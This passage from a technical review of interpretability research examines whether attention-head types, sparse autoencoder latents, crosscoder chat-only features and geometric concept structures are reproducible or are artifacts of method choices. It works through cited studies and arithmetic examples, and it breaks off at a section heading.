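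Two clusters separated most heads in the last layers from most of the others, both on ImageNet photographs and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images. With three clusters, the larger model's extra cluster contained heads from the last three layers on CIFAR-100 but heads scattered throughout the network on ImageNet. Silhouette scores stayed between 0.07 and 0.14 for every number of clusters from two to ten. Książek and colleagues sensibly describe the clusters as tendencies rather than sharp groups.

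The same study separately names some types using maps of how each head connects the patches of a picture. A head counts as a "router" if, in at least 75% of pictures, at least 96% of the patches have nearly the same value, with a few extreme exceptions. By this rule, 11 of 72 heads in the smaller model and 17 of 144 in the larger one are routers. Masking the most extreme patch made about half of the routers fail the rule, and the map then often showed the outline of the pictured object. At least some routers may therefore be ordinary shape-sensitive heads with a few extreme values.

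Książek and colleagues also removed most heads and retrained the rest of the network. The heads they kept included routers and other kinds. In one version with only 12 heads left, removing the router L11H6 lowered accuracy by 31.3 percentage points, but removing any head may do a lot of damage when so few remain. The selection also varied between runs. When they trained a 24-head version of the larger model to imitate the original, runs with three random seeds had at most four heads in common. These results weakly support the types, and they don't test the clusters because the selection method never used them.

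Researchers who compare heads by their weights don't have to choose pictures or texts, but they still have to choose a measure. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared two measures of how strongly the output of one GPT-2 head feeds into a later head. One counts directions with large weights more, and the other counts all of a head's directions equally. Across all pairs of heads, the rank correlation between the measures was 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, it was between −0.25 and 0.19. A diagram of the strongest connections, which is what researchers usually draw, would therefore look very different depending on the measure.

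### A recurring type with little effect

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, ran a more independent test. Their models completed patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. In Llama-3.1-70B, they selected the 20 heads whose outputs best matched the brain activity of people doing the same task, and clustered them by where they attended. One cluster, which they called "repetition" heads, attended more to repeated symbols, and another, the "novelty" heads, attended more to the symbol that occurred only once.

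They then clustered the top 20 heads of 17 models separately. A novelty-like profile appeared in all 17 and a repetition-like one in 13, although the number of clusters ranged from three to 13. The profiles recur across models, but they may not be two separate types. Across all heads in Llama-3.1-70B, similarity to one profile correlated at −0.83 with similarity to the other, so the profiles look more like opposite ends of a scale. With a cut-off of 0.5, nearly half of all heads in the average model counted as novelty heads.

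Removing heads showed that the novelty label is a poor guide to which heads matter for the task. Llama-3.1-70B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly with all its heads, and 63.5% without the 800 heads most similar to the novelty profile. Without 800 random heads, it typically answered fewer than half correctly. Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, by up to 11.2 percentage points on average across the models. Pinier and colleagues removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can give misleading results and may have done so in GPT-2. But they removed the random heads the same way, so the method alone is unlikely to explain why removing novelty heads did less harm.

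## Do separately trained dictionaries find the same features?

A trained network's neurons and attention heads are fixed, but latents vary from one SAE to the next because each SAE starts from random weights and learns its directions in training. If a network has features of its own and SAEs find them, two SAEs trained on the same activation vectors should end up with much the same latents.

### Changing only the random seed

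In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) ran this test on Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of the sixth MLP block, using the same 8 billion tokens of text in the same order. Only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, differed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in the other. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents one-to-one across the two SAEs, maximizing the average cosine similarity between partners. They did this once with the decoder directions, which rebuild the activation vector, and once with the encoder directions, which determine when a latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

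By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30%. The cosines between partners fell into a high group and a low group with few in between, so the exact threshold probably doesn't matter much.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

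Some of the unshared latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately when the latent would be active. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short fragments of words. A taxonomy built from the first SAE could include a category for these citations, while one built from the second might have nothing similar. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because it was so lopsided, and shared latents did have better descriptions on average. They conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up activation space, and that we shouldn't treat its latents as a full list of the model's features.

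### Size, sparsity and training time

Two runs can disagree even when there are real features to find. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) show this with synthetic data in *Position*, a paper urging researchers to measure agreement between runs. They generated vectors from 80 known features, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK SAEs with 160 latents. They too pair latents one to one, but their score is the average cosine between partners, ignoring minus signs. The latents matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. With so many spare latents, several can be good versions of the same feature, and different runs produce different versions.

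With too few latents (80 for 800 features), the match with the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs fell to 0.60. Allowing too many or too few active latents also lowered both scores. Low agreement can therefore mean that the SAE has the wrong settings. Paulo and Belrose's results partly fit this explanation, since their SAEs agreed less when they had more latents or more active latents per input.

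On Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between runs. This can't be compared directly with the 42% figure, because an average of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the latents have a match. Their SAEs were also half the size, read the residual stream instead of an MLP block, and used settings chosen because they gave the most agreement. The average was 0.96 for the most frequent group of latents and 0.51 for the rarest, so categories based on rare latents need more checking.

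Separately trained dictionaries may also differ because researchers stop training too early. Reconstruction error, the usual measure of progress, can stop improving long before an SAE settles on its directions. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic. Their reconstruction error stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the data), but at that point SAEs trained from different seeds matched no better than random dictionaries. The match kept improving for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at an average cosine of 0.73, about 2.4 times the random level.

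### The latents that rarely recur

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training made latents recur more often, but about 8% still almost never recurred after 10 billion tokens.

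Agreement also depended on the SAE's design. The table compares four designs with similar numbers of active latents. Hierarchical TopK trains a single dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Latents that recur almost always | Latents that recur almost never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
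| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Designs that fitted the data better showed less agreement between runs. ReLU SAEs can agree for reasons that have little to do with the network, because their penalty on total strength favours the same merged latents for every seed, like the "dog" latent in Dorrell's example. Their agreement therefore doesn't show that they are the best at finding the network's features.

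Latents that recur across dictionaries contribute more to the reconstructions and the model's predictions than those that rarely recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched off some of the recurring latents, both became clearly worse. Switching off four times as many of the rarely recurring latents did much less damage, even though the larger number roughly made up for their being active less often. Descriptions of the rarely recurring latents also mentioned substrings, or parts of words, in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for the recurring ones.

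Together, though, the latents that rarely recur span much the same region of activation space in each run, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE represents this region with different axes. To test the idea, they created 100 features in 32 dimensions and put 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always found the 80 features outside the plane, but the latents for features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

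This may well explain some of the disagreement in GPT-2. But the shared region there has about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole space, so finding the same region repeatedly is less impressive than finding the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that the explanation applies to every such latent.

This is a reason to train several SAEs when building a taxonomy, and to give a latent its own category only if it recurs across them. Latents that don't recur may still belong to a real group, but the random seed affects how the SAE divides that group.

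Small taxonomies can pass this test easily. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) derives types of reasoning step from a sentence-level SAE with only 15 latents. When the researchers trained it with five different seeds, an average of 93.3% of the latents matched, or 14 out of 15, so the seed had little influence on the categories. But the researchers gave every SAE 15 latents, so the comparison can't show whether the model's reasoning has 15 types of step or some other number.

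### Changing the size of the dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They wanted to know whether an SAE's latents are complete, meaning that no feature is missing, and atomic, meaning that no latent can be broken down further. The SAE with 49,152 latents has one for Albert Einstein, which can illustrate both of their methods.

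The test of completeness is called SAE stitching, and it moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. To stitch in the Einstein latent, we find the most similar direction in the smaller SAE. If the cosine similarity between the two is below 0.7, the latent counts as novel and we add it. If it is higher, adding the latent would represent the same information twice, so we replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE with the Einstein latent and any others from the larger SAE that resemble the ones removed. In either case, we then check whether the smaller SAE rebuilds activation vectors more accurately.

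Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were novel compared with the smallest, and adding latents like these tended to reduce the error. One of the novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's average squared error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller SAE was evidently missing some information about this phrase.

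Someone who thinks networks have their own features would expect this, since 768 latents are too few for everything a language model represents. The test of whether latents are atomic challenges that view more. A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the directions of another SAE's latents instead of on activation vectors. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 "meta-latents" on the 49,152 directions, using about four meta-latents for each direction. It broke the Einstein direction down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E.

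The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. To check the labels, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four wrong options were random latents, which could make the choice easy. For example, descriptions that mention scientists and Germany clearly fit a latent for Einstein better than one for rugby.

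The meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that large SAEs often combine simpler features, which the sparsity penalty encourages. For example, a large SAE might have one latent for blue squares where a smaller SAE has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

Peng and colleagues interpreted a similar result in the opposite way, treating the small SAE's latent as the mixture. If we can describe each dictionary's latents in terms of the other's, we can't tell from the descriptions alone which dictionary is more basic. It is also possible that GPT-2 has a separate Einstein feature whose direction happens to be close to those for scientists and Germany. A meta-SAE would still break it down, and the part specific to Einstein could be in the 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE doesn't explain.

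The size of an SAE affects how many categories a taxonomy of its features has. With three colours and three shapes, a small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a larger SAE trained on the same network could have nine, one for each combination. A count of feature types therefore means little unless the dictionary's size is given too. The Einstein latent also doesn't fit into a simple tree of categories, because it belongs under "Germany" as much as under "scientists".

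### How the interpretability score works

Many researchers judge latents by automated interpretability scores, without training a second SAE. A language model describes each latent, and a model then uses that description to predict when the latent is active.

In detection, the model judges whole texts. Paulo and Belrose used 40 examples to write each description, then tested it on 100 texts that activated the latent and 100 that did not. If the model were right about 90 of the active texts and 80 of the inactive ones, the score would be 170/200, or 0.85. Guessing would give about 0.5. Fuzzing is similar but uses marked tokens.

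The automated interpretability score measures how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, whether or not the network had to learn anything to produce that pattern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, showed how much this matters by training SAEs on Pythia models and on random versions of them. In one version, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In another, they kept the learned token embeddings and randomised the rest. The third was the model before any training. As a control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if it had appeared before.

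One hundred latents from each SAE were scored by fuzzing. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

Latents in untrained models may be easy to describe and predict because they respond to particular words. One was active on the word "papers", whether the papers were academic or abrasive. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread grew in later layers of trained models but stayed low in untrained ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had good descriptions.

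Random networks can have interpretable latents because they pass on structure from their inputs. Suppose an input vector is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the features' directions and *z* contains their strengths. If a layer multiplies *x* by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions are now the columns of WD, but the strengths are unchanged, so the output is as sparse as the input. This explanation is incomplete because transformers also contain nonlinear steps. In small simulations, the outputs of random nonlinear networks looked fairly sparse even when the inputs had no sparse structure, which suggests that the architecture also contributes to the sparsity.

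A latent in a random network can therefore describe a real feature of the text. Heap and colleagues don't deny that SAEs find more than this in trained models, but they argue that the average score can't show it. Recurrence across seeds was more informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues tested it on a GPT-2 with random weights, far fewer latents recurred than in the trained model, although descriptions of the random model's latents could still score well.

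This is slightly puzzling, since features inherited from the text should recur as well. The size of the SAEs may be part of the reason. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 latents can't have one for each, and SAEs with different seeds may have covered different tokens.

A taxonomy built from latents with good scores could be largely a taxonomy of words. Repeating the analysis on a random network would help identify the categories that don't depend on anything the model learned.

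Averaging the scores causes another problem, because a rarely active latent counts as much as one that is always active. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that in SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents typically accounted for 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that accounted for the most activation were also harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. A taxonomy can therefore contain thousands of clear categories and still describe the most active latents badly.

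### Known features and partly random dictionaries

With synthetic data, researchers can compare latents directly with the true features. In simulations by Korznikov and colleagues, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features, though this might be because some of the features were extremely rare. When the researchers made all 3,200 features equally common, the same three designs still explained roughly 67% of the variance, but one of them, BatchTopK, recovered only three features. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

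These SAEs had the right number of latents and the right average number of active ones, so wrong settings can't explain the failure. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because it limits the number of active latents on each input, while BatchTopK limits only the total over a batch of inputs. A taxonomy based on the BatchTopK SAE would have missed nearly everything, and the SAE's good fit to the data would not have revealed the problem.

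TopK also had the least agreement between seeds in GPT-2, so the design with the most agreement isn't necessarily the best at finding true features. But TopK's advantage may be limited to simple synthetic data. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with partly random ones on Gemma-2-2B, and the partly random versions were competitive for TopK as well.

Each SAE has three partly random versions. A frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. A frozen encoder does the same for the weights that determine when each latent is active. A soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move as long as their cosine similarity with their starting values stays at or above 0.8. The table shows the results for BatchTopK. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single latent. The editing score measures whether changing latents can, for example, make the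 model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as the language spoken in Paris.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The partly random SAEs also came close to the fully trained ones on interpretability. Across models and layers, full training gave a significantly better fit in all 30 comparisons, but significantly better probing in only 21 and better editing in only 20.

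These comparisons show that a good score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. They are less convincing as evidence that the latents are meaningless, because the interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, and an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn this. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value still has a component of length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 that can point in any direction perpendicular to the start. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has almost no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with any particular feature, but it could reach 0.6, which may be enough for useful edits.

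Retraining with a different seed should reveal these latents. If two of them started at right angles and each moved as far as allowed towards the same feature, their cosine would be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7. This test works only if the starting values differ. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions can stay close to their starting values even after most of the improvement in fit has occurred, so some matches between Gemma Scope dictionaries may come from their shared seed.

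## Which features does chat training add to a model?

A single dictionary can also describe both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the chat model made by training it further on conversations. Researchers can then look for latents that only the chat model uses and ask whether chat training created them. The first attempt found thousands of these latents, but many of them came from the penalty used to train the dictionary.

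### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a variant of the SAE called a crosscoder. To compare two models, it takes activation vectors for the same text from the same layer of each. Every latent has one activation *f*, computed from both vectors, and two directions, d_base and d_chat. The base directions rebuild the base model's vector and the chat directions rebuild the chat model's. Training minimises the squared errors for both models plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum over all latents of

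f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖).

If only the chat model represents a concept, a base direction for it doesn't reduce the error, so the penalty shrinks that direction to zero. The lengths of a latent's base and chat directions should therefore show which model uses it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, with a large group shared by both models and between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model. They took the model-specific latents to be features that the model learned or forgot in the later training. They called the work very preliminary and reported that most of these latents were hard to interpret.

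### How the penalty creates chat-only latents

A concept that the base model lacks should have a base direction of length zero, but a base direction of length zero doesn't prove that the base model lacks the concept. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a concept look chat-only when both models have it.

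They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the latent's activation is 1. If *c* and *b* are the lengths of its chat and base directions, the crosscoder minimises

(1 − c)² + (0.3 − b)² + λ(c + b).

The best lengths are *c* = 1 − λ/2 and *b* = 0.3 − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, *c* is 0.7 and *b* is 0. The latent looks chat-only, although the base model represents the concept at 30% of the chat model's strength. The missing part becomes reconstruction error for the base model.

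The other problem, latent decoupling, occurs because the penalty on a shared latent is no lower than the penalty on two separate copies. If a shared latent has an activation of 3 and both its directions have length 1, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, leaving out the factor λ. A chat-only copy and a base-only copy reconstruct the same vectors with the same total penalty, 3 × (0 + 1) + 3 × (1 + 0) = 6.

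Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents needed when the models use a concept in partly different contexts. An accurate dictionary would have three latents, with a shared one for contexts in which both models use the concept, a chat-only one for contexts in which only the chat model uses it, and a base-only one for contexts in which only the base model uses it. Two latents, one for each model, can replace these three without changing the penalty. In the table, all activations and lengths are 1.

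| Which model uses the concept | Penalty with three latents | Active latents | Penalty with two latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chat only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tie depends on adding the two lengths. If the penalty instead treated both directions as one long vector, it would be 3 × √2, or about 4.2, for the shared latent in the first example and still 6 for the two copies. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this version produces no model-exclusive latents, so the three groups in Claude depended partly on how the penalty combined the two lengths. The result doesn't prove that the models have no exclusive features, because a joint penalty puts almost no pressure on a short direction to shrink to zero.

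Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in frequency with synthetic data when 1,024 latents had to cover 700 known features, but not when 4,096 latents covered 450. Their explanation is that a shared latent reduces the error in both models, so when latents are scarce, an exclusive one has to be active more often to be worth including. This may be one reason so many of the original model-specific latents were hard to interpret.

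### Looking for the latent in the base model

To test chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed a method called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and its activations, and finds the multiple β that best fits a target *y* in each model, by minimising the sum over inputs of

‖β f(x) d_chat − y(x)‖².

The result is the ratio ν = β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means the base model's target contains almost nothing along this direction when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it contains about as much as the chat model's target.

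They calculate the ratio for two targets. The first, the part of the activation vector that the other latents leave unexplained, reveals complete shrinkage. In the example above, β is 0.3/0.7 for the base model and 1/0.7 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.3, the concept's true relative strength. The second target, the crosscoder's reconstruction, reveals decoupling. The ratio is 1 if a base-only copy is active whenever the chat-only latent is, and 0.5 if the copy is active on only half of those inputs, with equal strengths.

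A latent counts as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because other latents with overlapping directions can raise that ratio even for a genuine chat feature.

Minder and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and its chat version. Their L1 crosscoder had 73,728 latents, of which 3,176 looked chat-only, and most of these failed the test. Some error ratios reached about 0.5. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the reconstruction ratio for 18% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that covers the middle 95% of shared latents. Most of the failures were therefore latents that the base model seemed to contain only in part, and the number of these that fail depends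 on the cut-offs.

There was also direct evidence of decoupling. In 109 cases, the directions of a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different texts. The "chat-only" label was wrong for these pairs because both models had the concept, but it partly described when the chat model used it. Decoupling might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models they compared, since each decoupled concept adds one exclusive latent to each model's count.

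The problem recurred in other training runs. A crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same Gemma models had almost the same overlap with shared latents (17.7%), and L1 crosscoders for two Llama models also had many false chat-only latents.

### What remained under a different penalty

Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no penalty on length, so a weak base direction no longer has to shrink. For a batch of *n* inputs, it keeps the activations with the 100 × *n* largest values of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) and sets the rest to zero. Because this limits the number of active latents, decoupling is now discouraged, as two copies use two active latents where a shared latent uses one. The L1 crosscoder also had about 100 active latents per input, so the two were about equally sparse.

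| Group | Lengths of the two directions | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | Chat direction at most a fifth as long as base | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | Shorter direction at least four fifths as long as the other | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | Base direction at most a fifth as long as chat | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the 134 chat-only latents passed the latent-scaling test. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

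Many genuine chat-specific latents must lie outside the strict chat-only group, so its 134 latents are not a full count of the features that chat training added to Gemma. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 latents that the L1 crosscoder had classed as chat-only with the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model. More of the BatchTopK latents passed at every threshold they used.

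Several of the 134 latents make sense for a chatbot. One responds to a request for bomb-making instructions but not to a remark about disliking French people, and another does the reverse. Others respond when the user states something false, asks about the model's feelings or specifies how long the answer should be. One responds when the user asks for the current price of gold, which requires information the model doesn't have, but not when the user asks what determines the price.

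About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. The independently trained crosscoder, which was trained without Gemma's chat format, had only 265 chat-only latents among 16,384. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing markers and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons. The chat-only category may therefore depend on the choice of text as well as the choice of penalty.

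### Do these latents make the base model behave like the chat model?

A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what it writes. To test for an effect, Minder and Dumas took the base model's activation vectors at the middle layer and replaced the base version of selected latents with the chat version. They passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the next-token predictions with the real chat model's. They measured the difference using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of predictions are identical.

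For each crosscoder, the study ranked 3,176 latents by how strongly the lengths of their directions favoured the chat model, then tested the top and bottom halves separately. The table gives the reduction in KL divergence compared with replacing nothing. The early tokens are the second to the tenth of each answer, where the two models differ most.

| Latents replaced | Early tokens | Whole answer |
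|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, top half | 50% | 18% |
| BatchTopK, bottom half | 6% | 5% |
| L1, top half | 29% | 15% |
| L1, bottom half | 41% | 14% |
| All latents, either crosscoder | 78% | 59% |

When the BatchTopK latents were ranked by the lengths of their directions, those that looked most chat-specific mattered much more than the others. The same ranking of the L1 latents didn't show which ones mattered over whole answers, and for the early tokens the lower-ranked latents mattered more. When the L1 latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured similar information, but the lengths of its directions were a poor guide to which latents held it.

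Each half contained 1,588 latents, so the test is better evidence for the ranking than for any one of the 134 latents. Using the chat model's vectors at the turn markers and the base model's everywhere else also reduced the early divergence by about half. Much of the difference between the models is evidently at those few positions.

Steering gives some evidence about individual latents. When Minder and colleagues added the direction for harmful requests while the chat model read "How do I make cheese?", it generated a refusal to provide instructions. The direction for stereotypes, at five times the strength, produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the response went on to discuss making cheese.

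### Differences that the new penalty can miss

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. Minder and colleagues point out that it chooses a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When they removed this bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the number that passed the test did not increase.

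The bias matters more when training has changed very little. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models trained to have narrow, known behaviours, such as believing a false fact or hiding a secret word. They report that existing crosscoders, including BatchTopK ones, consistently missed the features responsible, because a rare change contributes little to the total error. Their version reserves 80% of its latents for predicting how the two models' activation vectors differ. Steering with its top latents reliably changed the behaviours. A short list of chat-only features from an ordinary crosscoder is therefore weak evidence that training changed little else.

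Reserving latents also has drawbacks. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) assign some latents to each model in advance and fix their length in the other model at zero. On synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. The analyst also has to decide how many latents will be exclusive, much like choosing *k* in k-means.

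Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked the labels separately. They fitted a linear map from one model's activation vectors to the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction into the other model, and steered both models. A latent scored as exclusive if steering affected the two models differently. In a comparison of Llama and Qwen models, the reserved latents scored higher than the most one-sided latents of a standard BatchTopK crosscoder. Even those one-sided latents had decoder vectors of nonzero length in both models, so exclusivity under BatchTopK is a matter of degree.

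### Specific to the chat model, or new?

Passing the latent-scaling test doesn't prove that chat training created a concept, because the test measures the base model only along the chat model's direction. If the base model represents refusal in a direction at right angles to that one, both ratios can be 0 even though the concept was there before chat training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises this problem for BatchTopK crosscoders too. Further training can rotate a feature's direction, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. The review recommends treating supposedly exclusive features as hypotheses.

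Minder and colleagues accept that their method has a similar limit. It can't separate new concepts from old ones that the chat model uses in new situations. A base model was trained on plenty of refusals and false statements, so chat training probably didn't create those concepts. Changing the penalty removed most of a false category and left a smaller one that does distinguish the two Gemma models, but "chat-specific" describes it better than "created by chat training".

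## Do concepts form simplices, right angles and circles?

Besides listing a model's features in a dictionary, researchers have looked for shapes in how concepts are arranged. These shapes are hard to interpret because rescaling the coordinates can change angles and distances, and because random points in high-dimensional spaces often form some of the same shapes.

### Simplices and right angles

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model, where the final activation vector λ determines the probability of each possible next token. Each token *y* has a vector γ(y), called its unembedding, and its probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)).

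They reported that a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} forms a simplex, which is a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. They also reported that hierarchically related concepts form right angles, in the sense that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the vector we add to it to get "mammal". For example, if "animal" is (3, 0, 0) and "mammal" is (3, 2, 0), the difference, (0, 2, 0), is at right angles to "animal", but "animal" and "mammal" are not at right angles to each other, since their cosine is 0.83.

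The argument for right angles comes from steering. Adding a vector *v* to λ changes the log-odds of "sparrow" over "dog" by v·(γ(sparrow) − γ(dog)). If *v* stands for "animal" and nothing else, it should make both words more likely without favouring either, so this product must be zero. The same holds for every other pair of animals, so if the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" are averages over their words, the difference between them is also at right angles to *v*. Park and colleagues prove several results of this kind, assuming that vectors with such isolated effects exist.

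### What whitening does

As in Cain's hidden layers, an invertible matrix can change these angles without changing the model's predictions, and so can subtracting a fixed vector from every unembedding. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles, such as the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. They call the corresponding way of measuring angles the causal inner product, and estimate it by whitening the unembeddings:

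g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ).

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. Whitening shrinks the directions in which tokens vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that the variance is 1 in every direction.

Suppose a vocabulary has only four tokens, at (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). The coordinates have variances of 16 and 1, so whitening divides the first coordinate by 4. This moves the first two tokens to (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the cosine between them falls from 0.88 to 0. Whitening can therefore create right angles whatever the words mean.

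Park and colleagues also tried centring the unembeddings without whitening them, and the right angles between parents and differences disappeared. Their result therefore holds only in the whitened coordinates.

### How they tested it

They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. Each concept had at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B. They estimated each concept's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds a direction that separates a group from everything else while keeping the group tightly together.

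The researchers fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and tested it on the rest, using a scale on which words with the concept should score 1 and other words 0. The held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that words in the same category share a direction.

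They also steered the model with a vector leading from "plant" to "animal". This raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. The second figure varied between word pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22. Because only the scoring step comes after this intervention, the change is a dot product between the steering vector and the difference of two unembeddings. The test therefore measures the same geometry again and doesn't show that earlier layers use it.

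### The same shapes from random concepts

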